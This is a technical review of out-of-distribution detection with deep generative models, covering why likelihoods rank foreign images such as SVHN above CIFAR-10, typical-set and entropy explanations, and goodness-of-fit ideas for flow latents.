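# Out-of-distribution detection with deep generative models: why likelihoods mislead and what goodness-of-fit tests in latent space can do

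## Background: generative models, likelihoods and out-of-distribution detection

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a model's training data. Most machine-learning models are built on the assumption that the inputs they receive in use will resemble that data, and they return an answer even when the inputs do not. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give two examples in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*. A classifier of food photographs names a dish when a user uploads a selfie, and a driving system carries on past a kind of object that never occurred in its training. They want the classifier to reject the selfie, and the car to warn the driver and hand over control.

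Neural networks are often confident when they are wrong, which makes their errors more harmful. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, cite a case in which just rotating a picture of a handwritten digit makes a network predict a different digit with high confidence. A classifier learns the probability of each label given an input. Accuracy on the training distribution does not guarantee that these probabilities are right for inputs from elsewhere, so the classifier's confidence does not reliably indicate when it is wrong.

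A separate detector can supply the warning, but its builders usually have only ordinary data. *A review of novelty detection* explains that critical systems produce plenty of normal records but often too few abnormal ones to model. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, formally define an input as in-distribution (ID) if it comes from $P_{\mathrm{ID}}$, the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from some other distribution $P_{\mathrm{OOD}}$. The detector's builders have samples only from $P_{\mathrm{ID}}$, and they normally don't know $P_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ in advance. It might consist of selfies, or of pictures from a camera with a cracked lens. Anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition are closely related problems, and Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty,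 Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, remark that researchers use the names interchangeably.

### Changes in content and changes in appearance

An input can differ from the training data in what it shows, which is a semantic shift, or in how it looks, which is a covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives an example of each. A bicycle is a semantic shift for a vision system whose training images contained none, because it belongs to a new category. Nightfall is a covariate shift because familiar categories appear under unfamiliar light, and the system's performance will probably drop. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, where $X$ is the input and $Y$ is its label, covariate shift changes the distribution $P(X)$ while the set of labels stays the same, and semantic shift changes both $P(Y)$ and $P(X)$.

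By the definition above, both are departures from $P_{\mathrm{ID}}$, but whether a detector should flag both depends on the application. Factory inspection looks for surface differences between otherwise identical products, so the detector must catch changes in appearance. For classifiers, *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) instead counts an image that looks different but belongs to a known class as ID, and treats flagging it as a mistake. For example, if a classifier already handles snow well, a detector that rejects every snowy picture is of little use to it.

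Many generative models train without labels, which leaves $P(Y)$ undefined. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) instead distinguishes semantic from covariate shift using only the pixels. It uses a low-pass filter to separate an image's coarse structure from its fine detail. Under semantic shift, the distribution of coarse structure changes, while the distribution of fine detail given that structure stays much the same. Under covariate shift, the distribution of coarse structure stays the same and the fine detail changes. This distinction is workable but crude, because stripes are fine detail but distinguish a zebra from a horse.

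### Low density as a sign of novelty

When only ID data are available, an obvious approach is to estimate the density of the training data across the input space and treat low-density regions as OOD. Researchers usually trace this approach to Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), which examined when a trained network would remain reliable in routine industrial use. Bishop measured the novelty of each input, related it to the reliability of the network's output, and tested the procedure on monitoring oil flow in pipelines. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) credits him with first proposing to use a generative model this way, classifying an input as novel if its log-likelihood falls below a threshold. In the same year as Bishop, Roberts and Tarassenko's *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection* (1994)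 fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to records of a system's normal states and used a novelty threshold to detect epileptic seizures in medical signals.

In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) state the assumption that OOD inputs should receive a low likelihood if the model approximates the true density well enough. Likelihood here means the probability density that the trained model assigns to an input, usually given as a logarithm. The assumption requires both that the model is accurate even at inputs unlike anything in its training set and that OOD inputs fall where the true density is low.

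Statistical theory gives some reason for caution about detecting novel data by likelihood alone. *Novelty Detection with GAN* (2018) explains that, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test at a given false-alarm rate thresholds the ratio of the normal and novel data densities, $p_{\mathrm{data}}(x)/p_{\mathrm{novel}}(x)$. Without novel data, the denominator is unknown. Thresholding $p_{\mathrm{data}}(x)$ gives the same decisions only if $p_{\mathrm{novel}}$ is constant, meaning that novelties are spread evenly over the input space. Real novelties, such as photographs of a different subject, are far from evenly spread.

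### How a model yields a density

For decades, density-based out-of-distribution detection failed on images because nobody could learn a good density over thousands of pixel values. Deep generative models made this possible. Training typically maximises the average log-density of the training examples. As Nalisnick and colleagues explain, this is equivalent to bringing the model's distribution as close as possible to the true one in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions. A density must integrate to one, so raising it around the training data lowers it somewhere else, but the training objective does not specify where.

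An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN treats an image as a long sequence of numbers and predicts each from those before it. By the chain rule of probability, the log-likelihood of the whole image is a sum of the logs of these predictions:

$$\log p(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{D}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, $D$ is 3,072. The result is exact, with no approximation beyond the model itself.

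A variational autoencoder (VAE) starts from a short random vector $z$ with a simple prior distribution $p(z)$, and a decoder network turns $z$ into a distribution over images. The density of an image is then an average over every $z$ that might have produced it, and that average is too expensive to compute. A second network, the encoder, proposes a distribution $q(z\mid x)$ of plausible vectors for the image, which gives a lower bound:

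$$\log p(x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term measures how well the decoder recovers the image, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's proposal and the prior. The bound is tight only when the encoder's proposal is exactly right. A low bound on a foreign image can therefore mean either that the density is low or that the encoder does badly on that image. Nalisnick and colleagues left out generative adversarial networks, another well-known family, because evaluating their likelihood was an open problem.

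A normalising flow gives an exact density by a different route. It is an invertible map between images and noise of the same dimension. Write $f$ for the direction from image to noise and $z=f(x)$ for the result, the latent vector of $x$. The change-of-variables formula then says

$$\log p_X(x)=\log p_Z\big(f(x)\big)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The first term is the prior log-density of the latent vector. The second is the log-determinant of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of $f$, and it measures how much $f$ stretches or squeezes a small volume around $x$. A one-dimensional example shows why the formula needs this term. Suppose the data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and $f(x)=2x$ turns them into standard Gaussian noise. At $x=0$ the noise density is about 0.40, but the data density is about 0.80 because the data are packed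 twice as tightly. The Jacobian term, $\log 2$, accounts for this factor of 2.

A general determinant takes a lot of computation in thousands of dimensions, so designers restrict the map. Glow, the flow used in most of the early experiments, uses coupling layers. Each layer leaves half of its input unchanged and feeds that half to neural networks, whose outputs scale and shift the other half. The layer's log-determinant is just the sum of the log scaling factors.

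Reports often convert likelihoods to bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of dimensions $D$. Lower numbers mean higher likelihood. The Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on small photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension on held-out photographs of the same kind, compared with 8 for the raw files. With 3,072 dimensions, a gap of only 0.1 bits per dimension means the densities differ by a factor of about $2^{307}$.

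### Continuous flows and flow matching

A continuous normalising flow (CNF) replaces the stack of layers with motion over time. A neural network $v_\theta$ gives a velocity at every point and every moment, and a noise vector $x(0)$ drifts along it until, at time 1, it has become an image $x(1)$:

$$\frac{dx(t)}{dt}=v_\theta\big(x(t),t\big).$$

Running the equation backwards takes an image to its latent vector. The density follows the same logic as before, except that the change of volume now accumulates along the path. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give it as

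$$\log p_1\big(x(1)\big)=\log p_0\big(x(0)\big)-\int_0^1 \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\frac{\partial v_\theta}{\partial x}\right)dt.$$

The trace inside the integral is the divergence of the velocity field. The density falls where the divergence is positive, because neighbouring points spread apart, and rises where it is negative. In the one-dimensional example, the velocity $-0.69\,x$ halves every starting value in one unit of time. Its divergence is $-0.69$ everywhere, so subtracting the integral adds the same $\log 2$ to the log-density. For an image, computing the exact trace would take one differentiation per dimension, so practitioners estimate it from a few random probe vectors, usually fewer than ten.

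Early CNFs were trained by maximising the likelihood directly, which required solving the differential equation repeatedly during training. Flow matching avoids this. Each training step draws a noise vector $z$, a training image $x$ and a random time $t$ between 0 and 1, and computes the point $(1-t)z+tx$ on the straight line between $z$ and $x$. Given that point and the time, the network predicts the velocity along the line, $x-z$, and the loss is the squared error. Many such lines pass through or near any given point, and the inputs don't identify which line the point came from, so the network learns the average velocity. Following these averages carries the noise distribution to the data distribution, though individual paths bend. Bomatter and colleagues trained their CNFs this way. The loss doesn't involve the likelihood, which has to be computed afterwards from the trained velocity field.

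In practice the noise prior is nearly always the standard Gaussian, which is a factorised prior: its coordinates are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Its log-density is

$$\log p_Z(z)=-\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{D} z_i^2-\tfrac{D}{2}\log 2\pi,$$

so it depends only on the length of the latent vector and not on how the values are arranged. Shuffling the coordinates leaves it unchanged. Factorisation also means that the latent vector of one ID image, under a perfectly trained flow, amounts to 3,072 independent draws from the same bell curve, which is enough data for a goodness-of-fit test on a single image.

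### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each input a score, which is higher for inputs that seem less like the training data. The negative log-likelihood is one such score. Suppose five in-distribution inputs score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and five out-of-distribution inputs score 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10. An operator must choose a threshold to act on these scores.

| Flag every score of | ID inputs wrongly flagged | False-positive rate | OOD inputs missed | Share missed |
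|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 5 and 8 | 40% | none | 0% |
| 6 or more | 8 | 20% | 4 | 20% |
| 9 or more | none | 0% | 4, 6 and 7 | 60% |

The false-positive rate, which statisticians call the Type I error rate, is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags. Missed detections are OOD inputs that it fails to flag. ID data are enough to estimate the false-positive rate, but measuring the share of missed detections requires examples of OOD inputs, because that share depends on which ones occur. Some authors, including Yang and colleagues, treat ID as the positive class, so their false positives are missed detections.

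The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes the ranking without requiring a threshold. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. The example has 25 such pairs. The OOD input with score 4 outscores three ID inputs, those with 6 and 7 outscore four each, and those with 9 and 10 outscore all five, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84. Random guessing would give 0.5. Reversing the direction of the scores would give 0.16, and a value that far below 0.5 means that the score separates the two groups but ranks them in the wrong order. A detector with a good AUROC may still be unusable, since an operator who tolerates almost no false alarms cares only about the top of the ranking.

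Most of the experiments use a few collections of small images. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories, such as dogs, horses and trucks. SVHN, the Street View House Numbers dataset, has about 99,000 images of the same size in its standard training and test sets, all of digits on buildings. CelebA has more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, which researchers shrink to match the other two. In the usual experiment, researchers train a model on one collection, then test it with held-out images from that collection as ID inputs and images from another collection as OOD inputs. When Bomatter and colleagues trained a flow on CIFAR-10 and scored SVHN by its likelihood, the AUROC was 0.105, because the SVHN images mostly received higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 images.

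## The finding: foreign images can get higher likelihoods

In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues discovered the reversed ranking of CIFAR-10 and SVHN in flows, autoregressive models and VAEs. Hyunsun Choi and Eric Jang independently found it in Glow the same year.

### The 2018 experiments

Nalisnick and colleagues trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 and another on FashionMNIST, which contains small grey images of clothing. They used the first to score SVHN and the second to score MNIST, which contains handwritten digits in the same format as FashionMNIST. They also scored images of a single shade and images of random pixels. The table gives the average bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood.

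| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Constant shade | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Foreign collection (SVHN or MNIST) | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Held-out images of the same kind | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Random pixels | 15.773 | 8.686 |

The model assigns images of house numbers a higher likelihood than held-out photographs, by 1.075 bits per dimension. Over 3,072 dimensions, that makes the density of a typical house number image about $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical photograph. Overfitting can't explain the gap, because the house numbers also get higher likelihoods than the photographs the model trained on.

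The models did learn something specific to their training data. A Glow trained on SVHN gave held-out SVHN images 2.057 bits per dimension, better than the 2.389 they got from the CIFAR-10 model. But training on the right data improved the score by only a third of a bit per dimension, while house numbers score about one bit per dimension better than photographs even without it.

The reversal also appeared when a Glow model trained on CelebA was tested on SVHN. Another Glow model, trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories) than to ImageNet itself. The gap was large for SVHN and modest for the other two.

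The low-likelihood rule worked when the training and test datasets were swapped. A Glow trained on SVHN gave lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN, and one trained on MNIST gave lower likelihoods to FashionMNIST than to MNIST. Tests on these pairings alone would have suggested that likelihood was a good detector.

### Ruling out simple explanations

A few extreme images could have distorted the averages, so Nalisnick and colleagues plotted the full distributions. The whole SVHN distribution was shifted toward higher likelihoods. PixelCNN and a VAE showed the same reversal on both dataset pairs, so it did not come from the way flows compute a density.

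They then split Glow's log-likelihood into its two terms, the prior log-density of the latent vector and the log-determinant of the Jacobian. The prior term was slightly lower for SVHN, as one would hope, but the Jacobian term was higher by enough to outweigh it. To test whether the Jacobian term was responsible for the reversal, they trained a version of Glow whose coupling layers only shift values and never scale them, which makes that term identical for every image. SVHN still got the higher likelihood, and in this model the difference can come only from the prior term. The reversal can therefore arise through either term, depending on the architecture.

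SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. Nalisnick and colleagues also trained five Glow models from different starting points and averaged their likelihoods to check whether the reversal was an accident of one set of parameters. The averaged likelihoods gave nearly the same result as a single model.

### Newer models and a much simpler one

The models of 2018 were small by later standards, but the reversal also appears in newer ones. Bomatter and colleagues trained their 2026 flow-matching models for 500,000 steps each, with a modern image network and a different training objective from Glow's. For the model trained on CIFAR-10, the 150 test images with the lowest likelihoods were all CIFAR-10 photographs, although more than 70% of the pool were SVHN house numbers.

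The reversal doesn't need a deep model either. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, fitted an ordinary multivariate Gaussian to the pixels. Such a model consists of an average image $\mu$ and a matrix $\Sigma$ of the covariances between pixels, and its log-density is

$$\log p(x)=-\tfrac12 (x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)+\text{constant}.$$

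It cannot represent a dog or a truck. Its density is highest at the average image, which resembles no particular photograph. It still reproduced the pattern of the deep models, and its reversal on SVHN was more extreme. The table compares its AUROC with those of the flow-matching models and of PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN.

| Trained on (ID) | Tested against (OOD) | Flow matching (Bomatter and colleagues) | PixelCNN++ (Wang and colleagues) | Gaussian (Wang and colleagues) |
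|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | not tested | not tested |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | not tested | not tested |

When trained on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the Gaussian scored 0.11 against CIFAR-10 and 0.00 against SVHN. Wang and colleagues concluded that it is reasonable to doubt whether a defect of deep generative models causes the failure. Their result shows that the reversal can occur without a deep model, but it doesn't show whether deep models and the Gaussian fail for the same reason.

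### Simple, smooth images score high

Simple images, with smooth surfaces, low contrast and little fine detail, get higher likelihoods. In the first table, likelihood falls steadily from constant images through house numbers and photographs to random pixels. Images like those the model was trained on are in the middle of this order. Serrà and colleagues measured an image's simplicity by how far its file compresses, and used this measure to correct the likelihood.

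Likelihood rankings of different image collections could reflect other differences between them, so experiments that alter the same images are more informative. Nalisnick and colleagues washed out CIFAR-10 and SVHN images by pulling pixel values towards mid-grey, and the likelihood of both rose, as their analysis of pixel variances predicts. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, made images rougher instead. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA and added faint random noise to the SVHN test images only. With almost no noise, the usual reversal appeared, but once the standard deviation of the noise passed about 0.01, the AUROC came close to 1. The images still showed house numbers, so the change in fine texture alone accounts for the improvement. The experiment helps explain why detection fails but doesn't provide a fix, because adding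 noise only to the foreign images requires knowing which ones they are.

Bomatter and colleagues found the same pattern when they used the likelihood of their CIFAR-10 model to separate corrupted images from clean ones. The corrupted images came from CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark that applies 19 artificial corruptions to CIFAR-10 test images.

| Corruption | AUROC of the likelihood |
|---|---|
| Reduced contrast | 0.19 |
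| Gaussian blur, zoom blur | 0.20 |
| Defocus blur, motion blur | 0.26 |
| Fog | 0.33 |
| JPEG compression | 0.45 |
| Pixelation | 0.61 |
| Glass blur | 0.84 |
| Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle noise | 1.00 |

This detector would usually rate pictures from an out-of-focus camera as more normal than sharp ones, but it would detect electronic noise almost every time. The AUROC averaged 0.59 over all 19 corruptions because near-perfect detection of some faults was offset by a strong reversal on others.

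The middle rows show that "simple" is only a rough description. Pixelation removes detail, as blurring does, but it slightly lowers the likelihood, perhaps because the blocks have hard edges. Glass blur, despite its name, adds local irregularity by scrambling neighbouring pixels. The likelihood seems to depend more on how predictable a pixel is from its neighbours than on how much information the picture contains.

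### Where the pattern weakens

The size of the reversal varies with the foreign collection. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, trained a PixelCNN on FashionMNIST. The model averaged 2.78 bits per dimension on held-out clothing and 1.50 on MNIST digits. KMNIST, a collection of Japanese characters that are denser than the digits, had a much smaller advantage over the clothing, at 2.48.

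Results for faces are less consistent. A PixelCNN that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.12 bits per dimension on held-out photographs, 2.13 on SVHN and 3.33 on CelebA, so faces got a lower likelihood than the model's own data, as detection by likelihood requires. The PixelCNN++ of Wang and colleagues gave a similar result, with an AUROC of 0.88, but the flow-matching model of Bomatter and colleagues performed at chance. The studies used different models and prepared the face images separately, and either difference might explain the disagreement. Knowing which two datasets are being compared is therefore not enough to predict how well likelihood will separate them.

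Likelihood can also barely distinguish ID from OOD images. Wang and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as ID data and the CIFAR-100 categories that do not overlap with it as OOD data. Both datasets come from the same larger set of web images, so they have similar textures and differ mainly in what they show. The AUROC was 0.49 for PixelCNN++, 0.56 for the Gaussian, and 0.51 and 0.59 for two VAEs.

Outside images, the evidence is mixed. Cao and colleagues examined a speech-synthesis flow that also gave high likelihoods to foreign samples. On tabular data, however, the low-likelihood rule works well. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested the rule with a simple flow against 13 other anomaly detectors on all 47 tabular datasets in the ADBench benchmark. It had the highest mean AUROC, 0.858, and the best average rank.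 They chose each method's settings to maximise its average AUROC on these same datasets, which requires labelled anomalies. The absolute figures are therefore probably optimistic, though every method was tuned the same way.

Kim and colleagues' claim that reversals are rare in tabular data depends partly on how they define a failure. They count one only if enough of the competing detectors beat the likelihood by more than a set margin. On the yeast dataset, the likelihood scored below 0.5, but so did most of the competitors, so they treated the dataset as hard rather than the likelihood as reversed. They attribute the difference from images to fewer dimensions and weaker correlations. Most of the datasets have under 100 features, compared with 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, and a column in a table is usually harder to predict from the other columns than a pixel is from its neighbours.

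### A case where low likelihood works

A flow trained on CIFAR-10 images can still be a useful likelihood detector if foreign inputs get lower likelihoods than legitimate ones. *FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter designed to protect intrusion detection systems in energy networks. An attacker can copy such a system by sending it many queries and training a substitute on its answers. Some attacks use synthetic queries and need no real data. The filter uses a flow-matching model trained on legitimate inputs and blocks any query whose likelihood falls below a threshold.

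Schwarzer and colleagues tested the filter with CIFAR-10 photographs as the legitimate queries and used two published attacks, MAZE and DisGUIDE, to generate the attack queries. Each test contained 200 legitimate queries and 200 attack queries. They have not yet tested the filter on network traffic.

| Attack | AUROC | Attack queries caught | Legitimate queries blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE | 0.92 | 96.5% | 17% |
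| DisGUIDE | 1.00 | 100% | 17% |

The results did not change when the attacker spread the queries over 100 client identities, because the filter checks each query separately. PRADA, a competing detector that gathers statistics for each client, went from catching more than 80% of attack queries to none. The evidence is thin, with one dataset and one run per condition. The filter also blocks one legitimate query in six, which would be too many for most services.

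Schwarzer and colleagues knew of the reversal and state that whether attacks get higher or lower likelihoods must be calibrated for the data and model at hand. Legitimate queries are enough to set the threshold, but finding out whether attacks fall above or below it requires examples of attacks, and the result holds only for the attacks examined. Schwarzer and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could narrow the gap between attacks and legitimate queries by optimising queries against the density model. Bomatter and colleagues' results suggest how this might happen, since their flow trained on CIFAR-10 gave most blurred photographs a higher likelihood than sharp ones.

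## Density is not probability: why even a correct model can mislead

Likelihood can rank out-of-distribution inputs above in-distribution ones even when the model matches the in-distribution density exactly. Density is probability per unit of volume, so a region's probability depends on its volume as well as the density inside it. In thousands of dimensions, volumes differ so much that the densest region can hold almost no probability. The arguments below all assume a perfect model but start from different premises about the data. Differences in log-density are in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

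### Samples avoid the densest point

A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has as many coordinates as a CIFAR-10 image has values. The squared length of a sample is the sum of its squared coordinates, each of which averages 1. The sum therefore averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of only about 78, so the length stays close to $\sqrt{3072}\approx 55.4$. More than 99% of samples lie between 53.4 and 57.4 from the origin.

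The density, however, is highest at the origin. For a typical sample $x$,

$$\log p(0)-\log p(x)=\tfrac12\lVert x\rVert^2\approx\tfrac12\cdot 3072=1{,}536\ \text{nats}.$$

The origin is $e^{1536}$ times denser than a typical sample, yet in practice no sample lands near it, because the region around it has so little volume. The area of a sphere of radius $r$ in this space grows as $r^{3071}$. Going from radius 1 to radius 2 multiplies the area by $2^{3071}$, while the density falls only to about a fifth. The growth in area outweighs the fall in density until the radius reaches about 55.4, and beyond that the density falls faster than the area grows. The probability that a sample lands within even half that radius is below $10^{-424}$.

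Information theory has a name for the region where the samples do land, the typical set. It contains the points whose log-density is close to the average log-density. In symbols, a point belongs to it if

$$\big|-\log p(x)-H(p)\big|\le\epsilon,$$

where $H(p)=-\mathbb{E}[\log p(X)]$ is the entropy of the distribution and $\epsilon$ is a chosen tolerance. For the standard Gaussian the condition becomes $\tfrac12\big|d-\lVert x\rVert^2\big|\le\epsilon$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. This describes a thin shell of radius $\sqrt d$, and the origin is not in it.

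Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that the same thing happens with images. They illustrated this with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but every sample has noise in thousands of pixels, so none looks plain. Similarly, their trained FashionMNIST model gave an all-black image the highest density of any input they tried but never generated one, and their CIFAR-10 model never generated anything like a house number. They concluded that a detector should check whether an input is in the typical set, and built a test that flags likelihoods that are too high as well as too low.

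Diffusion models, a newer type that generates images by gradually removing noise, also have very dense regions that ordinary sampling misses. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) started from a partly noisy image and steered the model towards the densest clean images that could have produced it. The results almost always had higher likelihoods than ordinary samples. Starting from heavy noise gave blank images, light noise gave blurry pictures, and moderate noise gave cartoon-like drawings, even though the training data contained no cartoons. On a collection of face photographs, likelihood had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image.

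The typical-set argument can explain the reversal only if nearly all ID inputs have log-densities close to the average. This holds for the Gaussian because its log-density is a sum of many independent terms, whose fluctuations mostly cancel, but pixels are not independent. Wang and colleagues knew of comparable results only for log-concave distributions, which include the Gaussian, and for stationary ergodic processes, which are sequences whose statistics stay the same along their length. Neither describes photographs in general. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, also found that the probability of an image varies significantly with its content.

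The typical set would describe the data poorly if log-densities varied widely. Suppose half the images in a collection came from a standard Gaussian and half from a distant, narrower one with a standard deviation of 0.9. Log-densities would be about 324 nats higher on average in the narrower half, with a spread of about 39 nats within each half. The overall average would fall between the two halves, where there are almost no images.

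The argument also doesn't predict which foreign images will get high likelihoods. It shows that an input can have very high density and still be very atypical, but it doesn't explain why this happens with house numbers and not with random pixels. Choi and colleagues considered typicality as an explanation and concluded that it was not a crucial factor. Bomatter and colleagues (2026) repeat the typical-set argument, but note that Zhang and colleagues blame errors in the trained models instead.

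### Narrower distributions get higher likelihoods

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain why simple collections in particular should do well. Their argument uses entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Let $P$ be the ID distribution, $Q$ the OOD distribution and $P_\theta$ the model, with density $p_\theta$. If $q$ is the density of $Q$, the average log-likelihood of OOD inputs is

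$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta]=\mathbb{E}_Q[\log q]-\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\log\frac{q}{p_\theta}\right]=-H(Q)-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta).$$

The same steps give $-H(P)-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\theta)$ for ID inputs. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta]=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\theta)+H(Q)-H(P).$$

A detector that flags low likelihoods works only if the left side is positive. The first term on the right helps because it grows as the foreign data move away from the model. The second term is zero for a perfect model. The entropy difference does not depend on the model and is negative whenever the foreign data are less spread out than the ID data. The ranking therefore reverses for a perfect model if $H(P)-H(Q)$ is larger than $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$.

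A small difference in spread is enough. Let $P$ be the standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, and let $Q$ have the same centre but a variance of 0.81 in every coordinate, which is a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 1. For a perfect model,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\tfrac{3072}{2}\,(0.81-1-\ln 0.81)\approx 31.8,$$

$$H(Q)-H(P)=\tfrac{3072}{2}\,\ln 0.81\approx -323.7.$$

The sum is $-291.8$ nats, so OOD samples get a higher likelihood than ID samples by 291.8 nats on average. The log-likelihoods of ID samples have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3072/2}\approx 39.2$ nats, so the gap is more than seven standard deviations. These OOD samples are also easy to recognise by their distance from the origin, which is about 49.9. Fewer than one ID sample in ten trillion would be that close.

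OOD inputs can have a higher mean log-likelihood than ID inputs even when most individual pairs are ordered correctly. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem therefore add a bound based on Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean. If the difference between a random OOD and a random ID log-likelihood has mean $\mu>0$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then the OOD input has the higher likelihood with probability at least $1-\sigma^2/\mu^2$. In the Gaussian example this probability is at least 97%, so the AUROC of the likelihood is at most 0.03. The bound is loose, and the true AUROC is much closer to zero.

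The decomposition also explains the asymmetry in the experiments, where models trained on SVHN assigned lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10. If a perfect model learns the narrower Gaussian and the wider one is out-of-distribution, both remaining terms are positive, and in-distribution samples have a log-likelihood about 360 nats higher.

However low its entropy, an OOD dataset gets low likelihoods if it is far enough from the ID data. Moving the centre of the narrower Gaussian raises $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ and leaves the entropies unchanged. At a shift of about 0.44 in every coordinate, the divergence cancels the effect of the lower entropy, and for larger shifts the likelihood ranks the two groups correctly.

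### Trying the decomposition on real images

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure how much each term contributes on real data, because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions. The bits per dimension that Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2018 allow a rough estimate, because they also trained Glow on the out-of-distribution datasets. If a model is nearly perfect on the kind of data it was trained on, its average bits per dimension on held-out images approximate the entropy of that dataset. The extra bits per dimension for the same images under another model then approximate the KL term.

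| Bits per dimension | CIFAR-10 model, SVHN foreign | FashionMNIST model, MNIST foreign |
|---|---|---|
| ID images under the ID model | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Foreign images under the ID model | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| Foreign images under a model trained on them | 2.057 | 1.262 |
| Estimated KL term | 0.332 | 0.571 |
| Estimated entropy gap | 1.407 | 1.696 |
| Net advantage of the foreign images | 1.075 | 1.125 |

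On these estimates, the entropy gap is about four times the KL term for SVHN and three times for MNIST. The net advantages are measured, but splitting them into the two terms assumes that each model fits its own data almost perfectly. If the ID model fits poorly, the true entropy gap is smaller than the table's estimate.

The decomposition can also explain how much noise Kim and Yoon had to add to the SVHN images before the likelihood began to detect them. They proved that, after adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the foreign images, the average ID advantage is at least

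$$\tfrac d2\log\!\big(e^{2H(Q)/d}+2\pi e\,\sigma^2\big)-H(P)-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\theta).$$

The first term is a lower limit on the entropy of the noisy foreign images. The other two add up to the average log-likelihood of ID images, which can be measured. If we use the 3.464 bits per dimension of Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow and pixel values between 0 and 1, the bound turns positive at a $\sigma$ of about 0.01. The entropy of the clean house numbers hardly affects this figure, because most of the entropy at that noise level comes from the noise. Kim and Yoon's detector began to work at roughly the same level. The two studies used separately trained Glow models, so the match is approximate, but it supports the view that entropy drives this reversal.

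The decomposition does not imply that a perfect model would make the same mistake on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. It is an identity that holds for any model, so a reversal caused by a bad model satisfies it too. Perhaps no CIFAR-10 photograph could be a house number, in which case the true distribution gives such images zero density. For a perfect model, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)$ would then be infinite, and SVHN images would get a log-likelihood of minus infinity. Glow's estimated KL term is only about 700 nats per image. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge this and accept that poor model fit may be part of the problem.

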